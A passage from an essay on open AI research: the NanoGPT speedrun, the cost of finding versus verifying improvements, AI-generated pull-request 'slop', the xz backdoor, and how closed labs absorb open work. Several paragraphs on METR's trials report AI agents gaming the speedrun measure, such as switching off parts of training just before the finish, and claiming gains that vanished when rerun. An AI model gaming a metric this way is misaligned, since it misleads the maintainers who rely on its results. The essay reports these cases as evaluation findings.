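The list of records leaves out failed ideas, so it can't show how much searching each improvement took. In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate this by interviewing two of the most prolific contributors. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

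Checking a 1% improvement takes about $50 of computing. Karpathy's figure of $73 for 3.04 hours works out to about $24 an hour for the machine, and twenty repeats of a 1.43-minute run, each with five minutes of preparation, take a little over two hours. By this estimate, finding the improvement costs about fifty times as much as checking it. The ratio is far below 1,000 to 1 because experienced people don't try ideas at random. An hour of a maintainer's time to read the code would cost another three times as much as the computing for the check.

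AI agents try far more ideas, and their ratio is closer to Karpathy's. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on another track of the speedrun. That track fixes everything except the optimizer and its settings, and counts training steps instead of minutes. The search took about 14,000 chip-hours and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. One intermediate result was supported by 31 repeat runs. At the average run length, those would have taken about 43 chip-hours, or about 1/320 of the search total.

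The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but they depended on ideas that people had published. In one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and the agents couldn't improve on the baseline. The final record used a method called Contra-Muon, which one agent had found in a human contributor's proposal. It found the proposal only because Prime Intellect had to restart it, after which it looked at the public project again. So the swarm in Karpathy's argument may need ideas as well as computing power, and a project that publishes its results at least lets each searcher use everyone else's.

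### False winners

One training run is a poor check because a model starts with random weights. A different random seed changes those weights and gives a slightly different loss, so a useless edit can beat the record by luck.

Suppose a useless edit passes a test 1% of the time, and an edit that works passes 80% of the time. If a swarm tries 10,000 useless edits and 20 that work, about 100 useless edits and 16 good ones will pass. If a maintainer merges all 116, about 86% of the edits she merges will be useless. If she first tests them again with new seeds, about 13 good edits and one useless one will pass. This second round needs only about 1% as many tests as the first. It needs new seeds because the useless edits passed the first round by luck, so the original runs can't confirm that an edit works.

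The same problem arises inside autoresearch, which keeps an edit whenever the loss falls. If every edit were useless, the first would have one chance in two of beating the starting score, the second one chance in three of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 edits, the agent would keep about six useless ones on average. Each lucky score also becomes the score the next edit must beat, so the agent will discard some real improvements that are too small to beat it. Karpathy's later measurement therefore matters more than the count of 20. He trained a larger model with all the edits in place, and it reached the target sooner.

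METR saw AI agents make this mistake. It gave six agents up to $10,000 each to improve the speedrun's record from March 2026, and all of them appeared to make progress. When METR ran the final programs again, those from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were no better than the starting code. The Decoder reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's price for human labour, those gains are worth $2,500 to $3,750, so even these agents may have cost more than people doing the same work. METR thinks it could have run the agents much more cheaply, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts.

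The number of runs needed to check an improvement depends on its size relative to the noise. Averaging n runs shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so an improvement half as large needs four times as many runs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a test that accounts for this. An agent that claims a record must train its model eight times on seeds it can't choose, and the average loss must be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect says this extra margin of 0.0014 reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

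Those figures imply that single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0013. The luckiest of 10,000 useless edits would therefore appear to lower the loss by about 0.005 on a single run, more than three times the margin that Prime Intellect requires across eight runs. Prime Intellect's stricter rule also raised the number of steps a baseline program needed to pass, from the 3,250 that the speedrun had accepted to 3,290.

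Nobody has to run the full test on every idea. The agents that did best in Prime Intellect's trial tested an idea once, then on three seeds if the result was borderline, and on eight only if it looked promising. Volunteers who work on the chess engine Stockfish have long automated such staged testing with a system called Fishtest. Many of Prime Intellect's agents also found that running two versions of the code on the same seed removes most of the noise from the comparison, which lets them detect smaller improvements at the same cost. Weaker agents often rejected an idea after a bad result on one seed, or because of a bug in their own code. Wrongly rejecting a good idea may do more damage than wrongly accepting a bad one, because nobody checks the rejected idea again.

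### What repeat runs can't catch

Repeating a test with fresh seeds protects a project from lucky runs, but not from an edit that happens to suit the validation text. The speedrun's validation text is public and never changes, and contributors have tested ideas on it repeatedly for more than two years. An edit that helps only on these particular web pages would pass every repeated test. Projects can address this by testing claimed winners on held-out data, meaning text that nobody used during the search. The organisers of the MATLAB contests similarly scored programs on cases the entrants had never seen. Held-out data becomes less reliable with use, though, because every published score reveals a little about it.

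People and agents can also improve the measured time in ways nobody wanted. Early in the speedrun, some contributors used a setting that saved about three seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of preparation, which the clock didn't count. Jordan banned it after the 21st record. According to The Decoder, METR's agents tried several tricks, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish. These gains would have shown up in a repeat run, so a person has to read the code to rule them out. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas fit to merge.

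Rules that keep checking simple can exclude real improvements. In January 2025, a contributor reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than any official record at the time, by changing how the program divides text into tokens. Jordan found the result very interesting but couldn't count it, because the rules require everyone to use the same tokens.

Some edits help when they are first checked but stop helping later. Before Prime Intellect finished its search in May, the agents removed the parts of their best program one at a time to see which still helped. Some had become harmful, and removing them saved about 20 steps. That was a third of the agents' final lead over the human record, and it took only about 5% of the runs. In the August trial, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found pairs of edits that did harm separately but helped together. A project that tests every edit once,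 by itself, will miss both kinds of edit.

The code can also contain mistakes that don't show up in the score. METR describes an AI agent that noticed the speedrun's program had been ignoring one of its settings. Human contributors had missed this for months, although they all worked on the same public code.

### Whether the gains last on larger models

All these tests use models that are tiny by current standards, and an edit that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Karpathy accounts for this in a post that Fortune quotes, where he says the swarm's agents would tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". He told No Priors that labs already work this way, exploring on small models and extrapolating the results.

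Jordan measured the effect once, in October 2024, when he used the speedrun's code to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times as many as usual. Matching the largest version of GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233 with the speedrun's code and $576 with Karpathy's, or about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the speedrun was by then about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's code. Although the two comparisons use different targets, they suggest that most but not all of the gain carried over to the larger model. Jordan doubted that every trick would scale, and was most sceptical of those that impose extra structure on the model, such as a cap on the scores it gives to possible next words.

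The "time to GPT-2" record provides more evidence. Karpathy's agent searched for improvements on a 12-layer model, and he said all of its roughly 20 edits also helped a 24-layer model. He had earlier credited many of nanochat's improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun. However, both results concern models about the size of GPT-2 or smaller.

Muon is the best evidence that a speedrun idea can work at very large scale. The Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, open-weight models with hundreds of billions of weights or more. An idea that a few people could test in under half an hour also helped train models thousands of times larger. But people remember Muon because it scaled, and nobody has published a count of the speedrun ideas that large developers tried and dropped. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of speedrun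 scale or would be used in real training.

The only way to be sure about a particular edit is to train a large model with it. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of weights, so a model with a hundred times as many weights takes about 10,000 times as much computing to train. If the small model takes five minutes to train, the larger one takes 833 hours on the same machine, as long as the entire search through 10,000 ideas. Ten repeats would take ten times as long as the search.

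## When checking becomes the bottleneck

A project that accepts edits from strangers has to check the bad ones as well as the good ones. Karpathy compares searching with checking as if strangers submitted only the winning edit.

### The break-even point

Suppose one submission in k is a real improvement and each check takes r runs. On average, the maintainers need r × k runs to identify one real improvement. If it would take them S runs to find one themselves, accepting submissions saves compute only when k is less than S/r. In Karpathy's example, S is 10,000 and r is 10, so accepting submissions saves compute only if more than one in 1,000 is a real improvement.

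Volunteers who test their ideas before submitting them stay far from that limit. In the earlier example of a swarm, 16 of the 116 edits that passed a first test were real improvements, so maintainers who ran each edit ten times would need about 70 runs to find one. If volunteers instead submit every idea untested, and one in 10,000 works, ten runs on each would take 100,000 runs per improvement, ten times as many as the maintainers would need to search alone. Running each edit once and repeating only the promising ones would still take at least 10,000 runs, which is no fewer than searching alone.

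The limit is much lower when a person has to read the code. By METR's rough estimate, a 1% improvement to the NanoGPT speedrun takes about $2,400 of work to find, and checking it costs about $200 if a maintainer spends an hour reading the code. Twelve checks therefore cost about as much as finding one improvement, so if fewer than one submission in 12 is real, the maintainers would do better to look for improvements themselves.

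Cheaper searching lowers the limit further. If AI agents cut the cost of finding the improvement to $600, one submission in three would have to be real. Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing software tldraw, reasoned similarly when he closed his project to outside code. In *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*, Danjou quotes him asking, if writing the code is the easy part, "why would I want someone else to ..." A project that stops accepting outside code can still keep its own code public. Outsiders, including closed labs, can then copy it, but the project no longer gets their improvements back.

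Maintainers can also run out of time well before submissions stop being worth checking. Suppose they can check ten submissions a day and receive ten, two of which are good and get merged. Then another 40 start arriving each day, one of them good. The maintainers still check ten, chosen more or less at random from the 50, and now find about three good ones every five days instead of ten. The project improves less than a third as fast as before, even though it receives more good submissions.

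### Quality that no single number captures

Whoever merges an edit to ordinary software has to maintain it for years, so maintainers care whether they will still be able to understand and change the code, and automated tests can't check this.

In March, METR (2026) measured how much such tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a model's fix must pass. METR paid four maintainers from three of those projects to decide whether they would merge 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes by people, without being told who had written which fix. The projects had merged all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that had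 passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, whereas a person would normally revise a fix after comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated tools.

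The 68% is also a finding about reviewers, since maintainers disagreed with their own projects' decisions in about a third of cases. A project can average out noise in training by repeating runs with new seeds, but to average out disagreement between reviewers, it needs several people to read every edit.

Language models have the same problem. The speedrun's target is a loss, which a machine can compute, but users care whether a finished assistant gives them good answers. One way to test that is to show people answers from the old and new versions and ask which they prefer. If they choose the new version 51% of the time, distinguishing that from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons. At a minute per comparison, checking one small edit takes about 167 hours of human work.

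### A flood of cheap submissions

On GitHub, people propose changes to a project through pull requests, which ask the maintainers to merge them. Writing a plausible pull request used to require some knowledge of the project. AI tools largely removed that requirement, and during 2025 maintainers began to complain about "slop", low-quality AI-generated work that took its sender almost no effort.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests to 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a projection based on trends from 2023 and 2024. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, about 520 extra a week in total, or fewer than two per project. People who contributed to a project only once did worst, with a merge rate 18% below the projection. The underlying figures imply a fall from about 50% to about 40%. If every merged change was a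 real improvement, k rose only from 2 to 2.5 submissions per improvement, even for this group. The method can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in 2025.

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly labelled as AI slop. They found 1,786, the first from July 2024. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and then levelled off. About 98% were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers closed 90% of these, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those, Hugging Face's Transformers library and a small Python tool called Click, accounted for 42% of the total. The real number must be higher, because many maintainers close bad submissions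 without labelling them.

Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one pull request in four was low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was nearly a third. These figures probably overstate the waste, because the question grouped all AI-generated code with bad code.

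By any of these figures, the typical project is still far from the point where submissions take more work than they are worth, but some maintainers are overwhelmed. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors to the database software Apache DataFusion who submitted ten or more pull requests in a day. They often answered his review comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI replies. The project now limits how many pull requests a person may have open at once.

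The best-documented case is curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security holes. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg credits the scheme with finding 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which it paid more than $100,000. Somebody has to check such reports, just as somebody has to check edits to the code. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

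Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several remedies first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, he stopped paying for reports.

In March, curl returned to HackerOne, the platform that had helped it launch the scheme, and the slop reports had stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes more reports than before and much better ones. According to a summary of the post, the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to about 15% or 16%, although nearly every report showed signs of AI help. Curl had stopped paying for reports and AI tools had improved, so it is hard to say which contributed more to the change.

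But the better reports made the overload worse. In *The pressure*, a post from May that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that he was working longer hours than ever. Detailed, credible reports take longer to dismiss than obviously false ones, and may take a day's work even when they are wrong.

How many reports count as good also depends on what the project wants. Stenberg (2026) confirmed 5 of 45 findings from an AI tool (11%) as vulnerabilities, and another 36 were ordinary bugs. So k is about 9 if only vulnerabilities count, and close to 1 if any bug counts.

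### Code that may be hostile

A careless contributor wastes a maintainer's time, but a hostile one can do far more harm with a single edit and will design it to pass the project's checks.

The best-known example is xz, a small compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years, mostly alone. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful patches. Other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to share the work. Many people now suspect these accounts were part of the same plan. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions. Two versions released in early 2024 contained a hidden way into computers that used them.

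Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logging in to one of his machines took about half a second longer than it should have. By then the compromised versions had reached the test editions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable editions most people use.

No reviewer had caught it. The person who might have done so was overworked and had good reason to trust a colleague who had been helping him for two years. Openness helped in the end, because Freund could examine the software himself and publish what he found. But he was investigating a slow login, and he might never have looked if the attacker had been a little more careful.

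Checking for hostile code is harder than checking a claimed improvement. When Ana says her edit lowers the error to 3.27, the maintainers have one claim to test. To be sure the edit is harmless, they have to rule out everything else it might do. They can protect themselves while measuring the error by running the edit on an isolated machine, but after they merge it, everyone who forks the project will run it on their own machines.

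### Ways to filter submissions

Automated tests are the most popular remedy. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 people who work on open-source software, 73% said they would probably tighten them, and 71% would close submissions with obvious warning signs, such as a drastic rewrite, without reviewing them. Tests take almost no effort to run and catch code that doesn't work, but they are less effective against code that works but isn't worth having. In Raskin and colleagues' collection, maintainers said the problem was a failed build in 42 of the pull requests and changes that made no sense to them in 122.

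Stricter tests can also reject good code. OpenAI warns in a review of coding benchmarks that developers often write tests for one particular change, and these may reject a different but correct solution. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so rejecting good code seems a smaller danger than accepting bad code, at least in the three projects it studied.

Reputation saves a maintainer more time because it lets her decide what to read first. Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software he maintains. Transformers has an automatic filter that flags accounts that are new or have copied an unusual number of projects within a day. But AI makes a good record easier to fake. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, complains that people trying to impress employers can ask a model to pick projects, find faults in them and send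 in fixes. One practitioner quoted by Afroz and colleagues suspects that some people are building convincing profiles for attacks like the one on xz.

A project that filters by reputation also loses some contributors. Lamb used to give newcomers priority because his projects needed the help and some of them would stay. Now a stranger with a good idea waits longer for an answer, even though the chance to hear from such people is a large part of the case for working in the open.

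Staged trust is a compromise in which a newcomer may send in one or two small changes but has to explain a larger one before anybody reads the code. People who do well get more freedom. In the survey, 62% of maintainers would probably add a step like this before review, and 67% would require contributors to show that they understand what they are submitting. This should work better against slop than against attackers, since someone who wants a quick line on a CV won't spend two years earning trust, but the attacker Jia Tan did. However, the survey shows only that maintainers like the idea, because nobody in it had compared submissions before and after such a rule.

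Asking people to disclose their use of AI helps much less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which 78% of the project AI policies studied allowed AI help and 51% required contributors to disclose it. Yet in Raskin and colleagues' collection, only 14% of the authors had said at the outset that they used AI. When contributors do disclose it, a maintainer learns at most where the code came from and still has to check whether it is any good.

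The last remedy is to let AI review submissions. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use it to help vet them, and one interviewee in Information Age's *The Australians fighting AI slop in open-source code* calls AI agents "a low-cost filter".

Some of the most careful evidence on AI reviewers comes from their reviews of scientific papers, which is different work from reviewing code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of published research. When AI reviewers raised a point that the human reviewers had missed, it was correct 82% of the time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors and reviewers at the AI conference AAAI and found that 54% considered the AI reviews useful, while 49% thought the reviews had missed something a person would have caught.

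AI reviewers also tend to make similar criticisms. In the study with 45 scientists, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people. This weakens the case for using several AI reviewers. Three reviewers that each miss a fifth of bad edits would together miss fewer than one in a hundred if their misses were unrelated, but still a fifth if they all missed the same ones. An attacker could also run the same AI reviewer privately and adjust the code until it passes.

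### Whether a closed lab has the same problem

The closest evidence comes from a software company rather than an AI lab. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a firm with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The firm measured output by merged pull requests per engineer and set no limit on spending for AI tools. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and uses colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other changes at the company.

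The company got its doubling after ten months, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44. In their more cautious estimate, he and his colleagues attribute an increase of roughly 50% to AI, and the rest may have other causes. Because the number of developers had also grown, the total volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

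| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

(The last row counts only human reviewers.)

The company kept up partly through more human review, but mostly by using AI tools to review code. About half of all pull requests got human approval without a comment, much as before, while the share on which a person commented fell by nearly half. Reviewers were overloaded even though most of the code was good enough to merge. Developers merged about 85% of what they wrote, down from 91%, so k was close to 1.

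Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are encouraging for AI review, but He and colleagues note that the measures miss defects that take longer to surface and code that is hard to maintain. A company that stops reading its code closely may also take longer to notice problems.

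A closed lab would probably run into the same shortage if its agents wrote code faster than its staff could read it. It also has no better test than anyone else for whether code will be easy to maintain or an assistant pleasant to use. But it has some advantages over an open project. It can hire more reviewers and limit how many changes its own agents propose. It knows who its employees are, although one could still be hostile, and an engineer who submits careless work has to face the colleague who reads it.

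A closed lab that wants outside ideas can let an open project's volunteer maintainers reject the low-quality submissions, and then test only what they merge.

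## How closed labs copy open work and scale it

One-way access lets a closed lab use the open side's discoveries as well as its own, while open developers have only their own and whatever leaks out of the labs. This could let the lab improve faster even if it discovers much less, but that isn't guaranteed, because the lab may not get much use out of the discoveries it reads about.

### A small model of copying

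The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose open developers find improvements worth a units of capability a year, and a closed lab finds improvements worth b. The adoption share, f, is the fraction of the value of the open discoveries that the lab manages to put to use. The leak share, g, is the fraction of the value of the lab's discoveries that reaches open developers, for example through published papers, departing employees or distillation. In a year, the two sides gain:

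lab = b + f × a

open side = a + g × b

The lab therefore improves faster when

b(1 − g) > a(1 − f)

The left side is the value of what the lab finds and keeps to itself, and the right side is the value of what open collaborators find and the lab doesn't use.

Suppose a is 10, b is 4 and g is 0.3.

| Adoption share | Lab's gain | Open side's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 0.72 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
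| 0.8 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 14 | 11.2 |

With an adoption share of 0.8, the lab improves faster than the open side, although it discovers less than half as much. With a share of 0.6, it improves more slowly. If the lab can use everything the open side produces, it improves faster however large the open side is, as long as the lab has at least one useful secret. People who say a closed lab can take whatever the open side produces are assuming this case, the last row of the table.

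In any other row, the open side gains more than the lab if the open community is large enough. If a doubles to 20 while f stays at 0.8, the open side gains 21.2 units and the lab gains 20, because the fifth of the open work that the lab misses is now worth more than the work it keeps secret.

Adding more closed labs speeds everyone up but doesn't change the difference between each lab's annual gain and the open side's. Suppose there are three labs, each finding 4 units a year, and each learns the same 30% of the other labs' discoveries as the open side does. With f at 0.8, each lab gains 14.4 units a year and the open side gains 13.6, so the difference is still 0.8.

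The model also shows how openness can speed up the whole field while a closed lab improves fastest. In the example, open work triples the lab's progress from 4 units a year to 12, and the lab improves faster than the open developers.

The model leaves out the delay before a lab adopts open work, but this matters less than it seems to. If the lab takes a year to adopt each open discovery and discoveries arrive steadily, it is always a year behind on open work but gains just as much each year. Leaving out overlap is more serious, because when both sides discover the same thing, neither gains by copying it, so they get less from each other than the model predicts. The model's assumption that a discovery is worth the same to everybody is also doubtful when one side has far more computing power.

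### What decides the adoption share

Open work is free to download, but a lab still needs people who can read it, see that it matters and get it running. In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a company's ability to do this its absorptive capacity, and argued that companies build it largely by doing their own research. If they are right, b and f tend to rise together, and the labs that discover the most are also the best at copying. Labs can also hire people who already have these skills. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks computing power and AI progress, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

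Published results also contradict one another, and a lab has to find out which to believe. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, describes two such checks in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model it trained to write code. In part of that training, the model made several attempts at each programming task and learned from how well they worked. Some attempts ran past the maximum length, and published papers differ on whether to leave these out. Cursor tried leaving them out at small scale, saw no benefit and kept them in. It also rejected a formula that many open-source programs use to measure how far a model has drifted during training, because the formula becomes very noisy when the drift is large. Checking these ideas surely took less work than inventing them, but Cursor needed its own staff and experiments to do it.

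A sound result may also be worth less to a lab than to the person who found it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much a set of well-known improvements reduced the computing needed to train a language model. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that together they would make training 21.7 times as efficient, but the actual figure was 7.9. So if Ana measures an improvement on a simple model, she will tend to overestimate its value to a lab that has already made several others.

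A large lab may even have good reason to ignore a promising idea. Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs, those with the most capable models, may prefer methods they know because trying a new one that fails costs far more when the training run is many times larger.

### What closed developers have used

Closed developers have used open work. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model whose weights it kept private, lists rotary embeddings among the model's components. Researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, had published this way of representing word order the year before. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, which Facebook had created.

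Composer 2 is a better-documented case, and it involves weights as well as methods and tools. Cursor launched it in March 2026, and according to besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, the marketing didn't mention whose base model Cursor had used. Users spotted references to Kimi, Moonshot AI's family of open-weight models. Moonshot staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, and found it identical to Kimi's.

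eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base model and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

According to the technical report, Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. It chose Kimi after comparing base models on their coding knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's private code, and also considered how efficiently they ran. Cursor could test Kimi thoroughly before committing to it, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, can only query Composer 2 from outside.

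| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

(Scores are percentages from Cursor's own testing. GPT-5.4 is a closed OpenAI model.)

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, so it suits a model Cursor trained for that work. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is doubtful because Moonshot itself reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi. Still, a software company took a free model and, on the tasks it cared about, got close to one of OpenAI's best models at the time.

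If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing to train Composer 2 as Moonshot used to train the base model. Starting from Kimi therefore saved Cursor only about a quarter of the computing needed to train the final model. Cursor probably saved much more on research, because Moonshot had already paid for the experiments that showed how to build a good base model.

Cursor also used other open-source tools and published research. It ran its training on PyTorch and Ray, an open-source system for coordinating many machines, and moved data between chips with DeepEP, a library DeepSeek had released. It used a modified version of GRPO, a learning method DeepSeek had also published, with a correction from a later paper. Composer 2 itself is proprietary, but Cursor helped write a faster attention routine that the public FlashAttention project merged, and it published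 some of its code for multiplying matrices.

### What outsiders can't find out

People discovered the Kimi connection because copied weights come with a tokenizer. A borrowed method rarely leaves such an obvious trace. If a lab read about Ana's edit and changed one line of its own training code, nobody outside the lab could tell from the finished model.

Labs also publish less about their models than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. To estimate the adoption share, an outsider would need to know which open discoveries help on a lab's own models and which of those the lab has used. Labs don't publish either list, and they may not have them, since an idea from a paper can pass through several conversations before an engineer tries it.

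Epoch AI notes that big labs still follow the academic literature, which they would hardly do if they got nothing from it, so the adoption share f is above zero. But the answer in the example above changes at f = 0.72, and no one could determine from public evidence whether f is 0.6 or 0.8. The value of a lab's secret discoveries is even harder to estimate.

### Licences as a defence

Some open-source developers have changed their licences to try to limit what larger companies can take from them. The best-known attempts involve databases. Cloud providers, which rent out computers and software over the internet, were selling these databases as a service, and the original licences let them do so without paying the companies that wrote most of the code.

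In October 2018, MongoDB changed the licence for its database to require anyone who sells the database as a service to publish the source code of all the software they use to run that service. Three months later, Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB but runs on Amazon's own code. The licence covered MongoDB's code, so it couldn't stop another company from imitating what the code did.

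Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, adopted similar terms in 2021. Amazon took the last version released under the old licence and developed it separately as OpenSearch. When the database company Redis restricted its licence in March 2024, the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey within days, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Elastic and Redis have since offered their software under a recognised open-source licence again, alongside the restricted ones.

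A new licence applies only to later versions, so people can keep using the code they already have under the old one. The change can lower a cloud provider's adoption share from then on, and the provider has to write its own improvements or pay for them. It also has drawbacks for the company that changes the licence. The Open Source Initiative doesn't recognise MongoDB's licence as open source, and many outside contributors to Elasticsearch and Redis could choose a fork instead.

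Developers of open-weight models set comparable conditions. Meta's limit on user numbers keeps its largest rivals from using Llama freely. Moonshot instead requires credit. According to besthub.dev, a commercial product that uses Kimi K2.5 must display the model's name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue. The site argues that Cursor must be over the limit because investors value it at $29.3 billion. A company worth that much probably does take in more than $20 million, though its valuation doesn't prove it.

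Such terms work much less well for discoveries like Ana's. Copyright covers the text of her edit but not the idea behind it, so a lab can write its own version. A developer who wants to keep labs from using an idea has to patent it or keep it secret, and a secret idea doesn't help other open developers either.

### Ten times the computing power

A closed lab can also run whatever it copies on more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are Chinese developers known for open-weight models.

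Most of this money goes to experiments rather than to training the models that companies release. More computing therefore also leads to more discoveries, which raises b. MiniMax and Zhipu AI likewise spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying from the leaders hasn't spared them the cost of research. Even a developer that learned every secret on the day a closed model came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the closed lab would keep working during that time.

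A shortage of computing pushes poorer developers to look for methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek found several, including GRPO. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests. But OpenAI had shown a few months earlier that such a model was possible. DeepSeek also published its methods, so labs with ten times the computing could use them.

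Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, though it says the evidence is thin. The comparison also reflects which companies currently choose to be open, which is the main reason open developers have less computing power. Many open-weight developers are Chinese companies, and American export controls limit which chips they can buy. Meta, by contrast, was among the world's biggest buyers of AI chips when it released Llama.

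### Improvements that pay off only at scale

More computing power doesn't by itself make a lab improve faster. If a lab has ten times as much as an open project, and both adopt a method that halves the computing power needed for any given result, the lab's advantage is still tenfold.

Now suppose the method gives the open project a twofold gain and the lab a fourfold gain, because it works better in larger training runs. The lab ends up twenty times ahead, although both used the same published method. The answer to the dispute depends heavily on whether real improvements also work better at larger scale.

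Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, which left nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Gundlach's team then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million weights, to see whether the gains grew with model size.

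Most of the gains stayed about the same as computing increased, but the gain from switching to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, grew. The older design, called an LSTM, needed about 8 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend continues up to the computing budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much.

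The other exception was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the rule contributed a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

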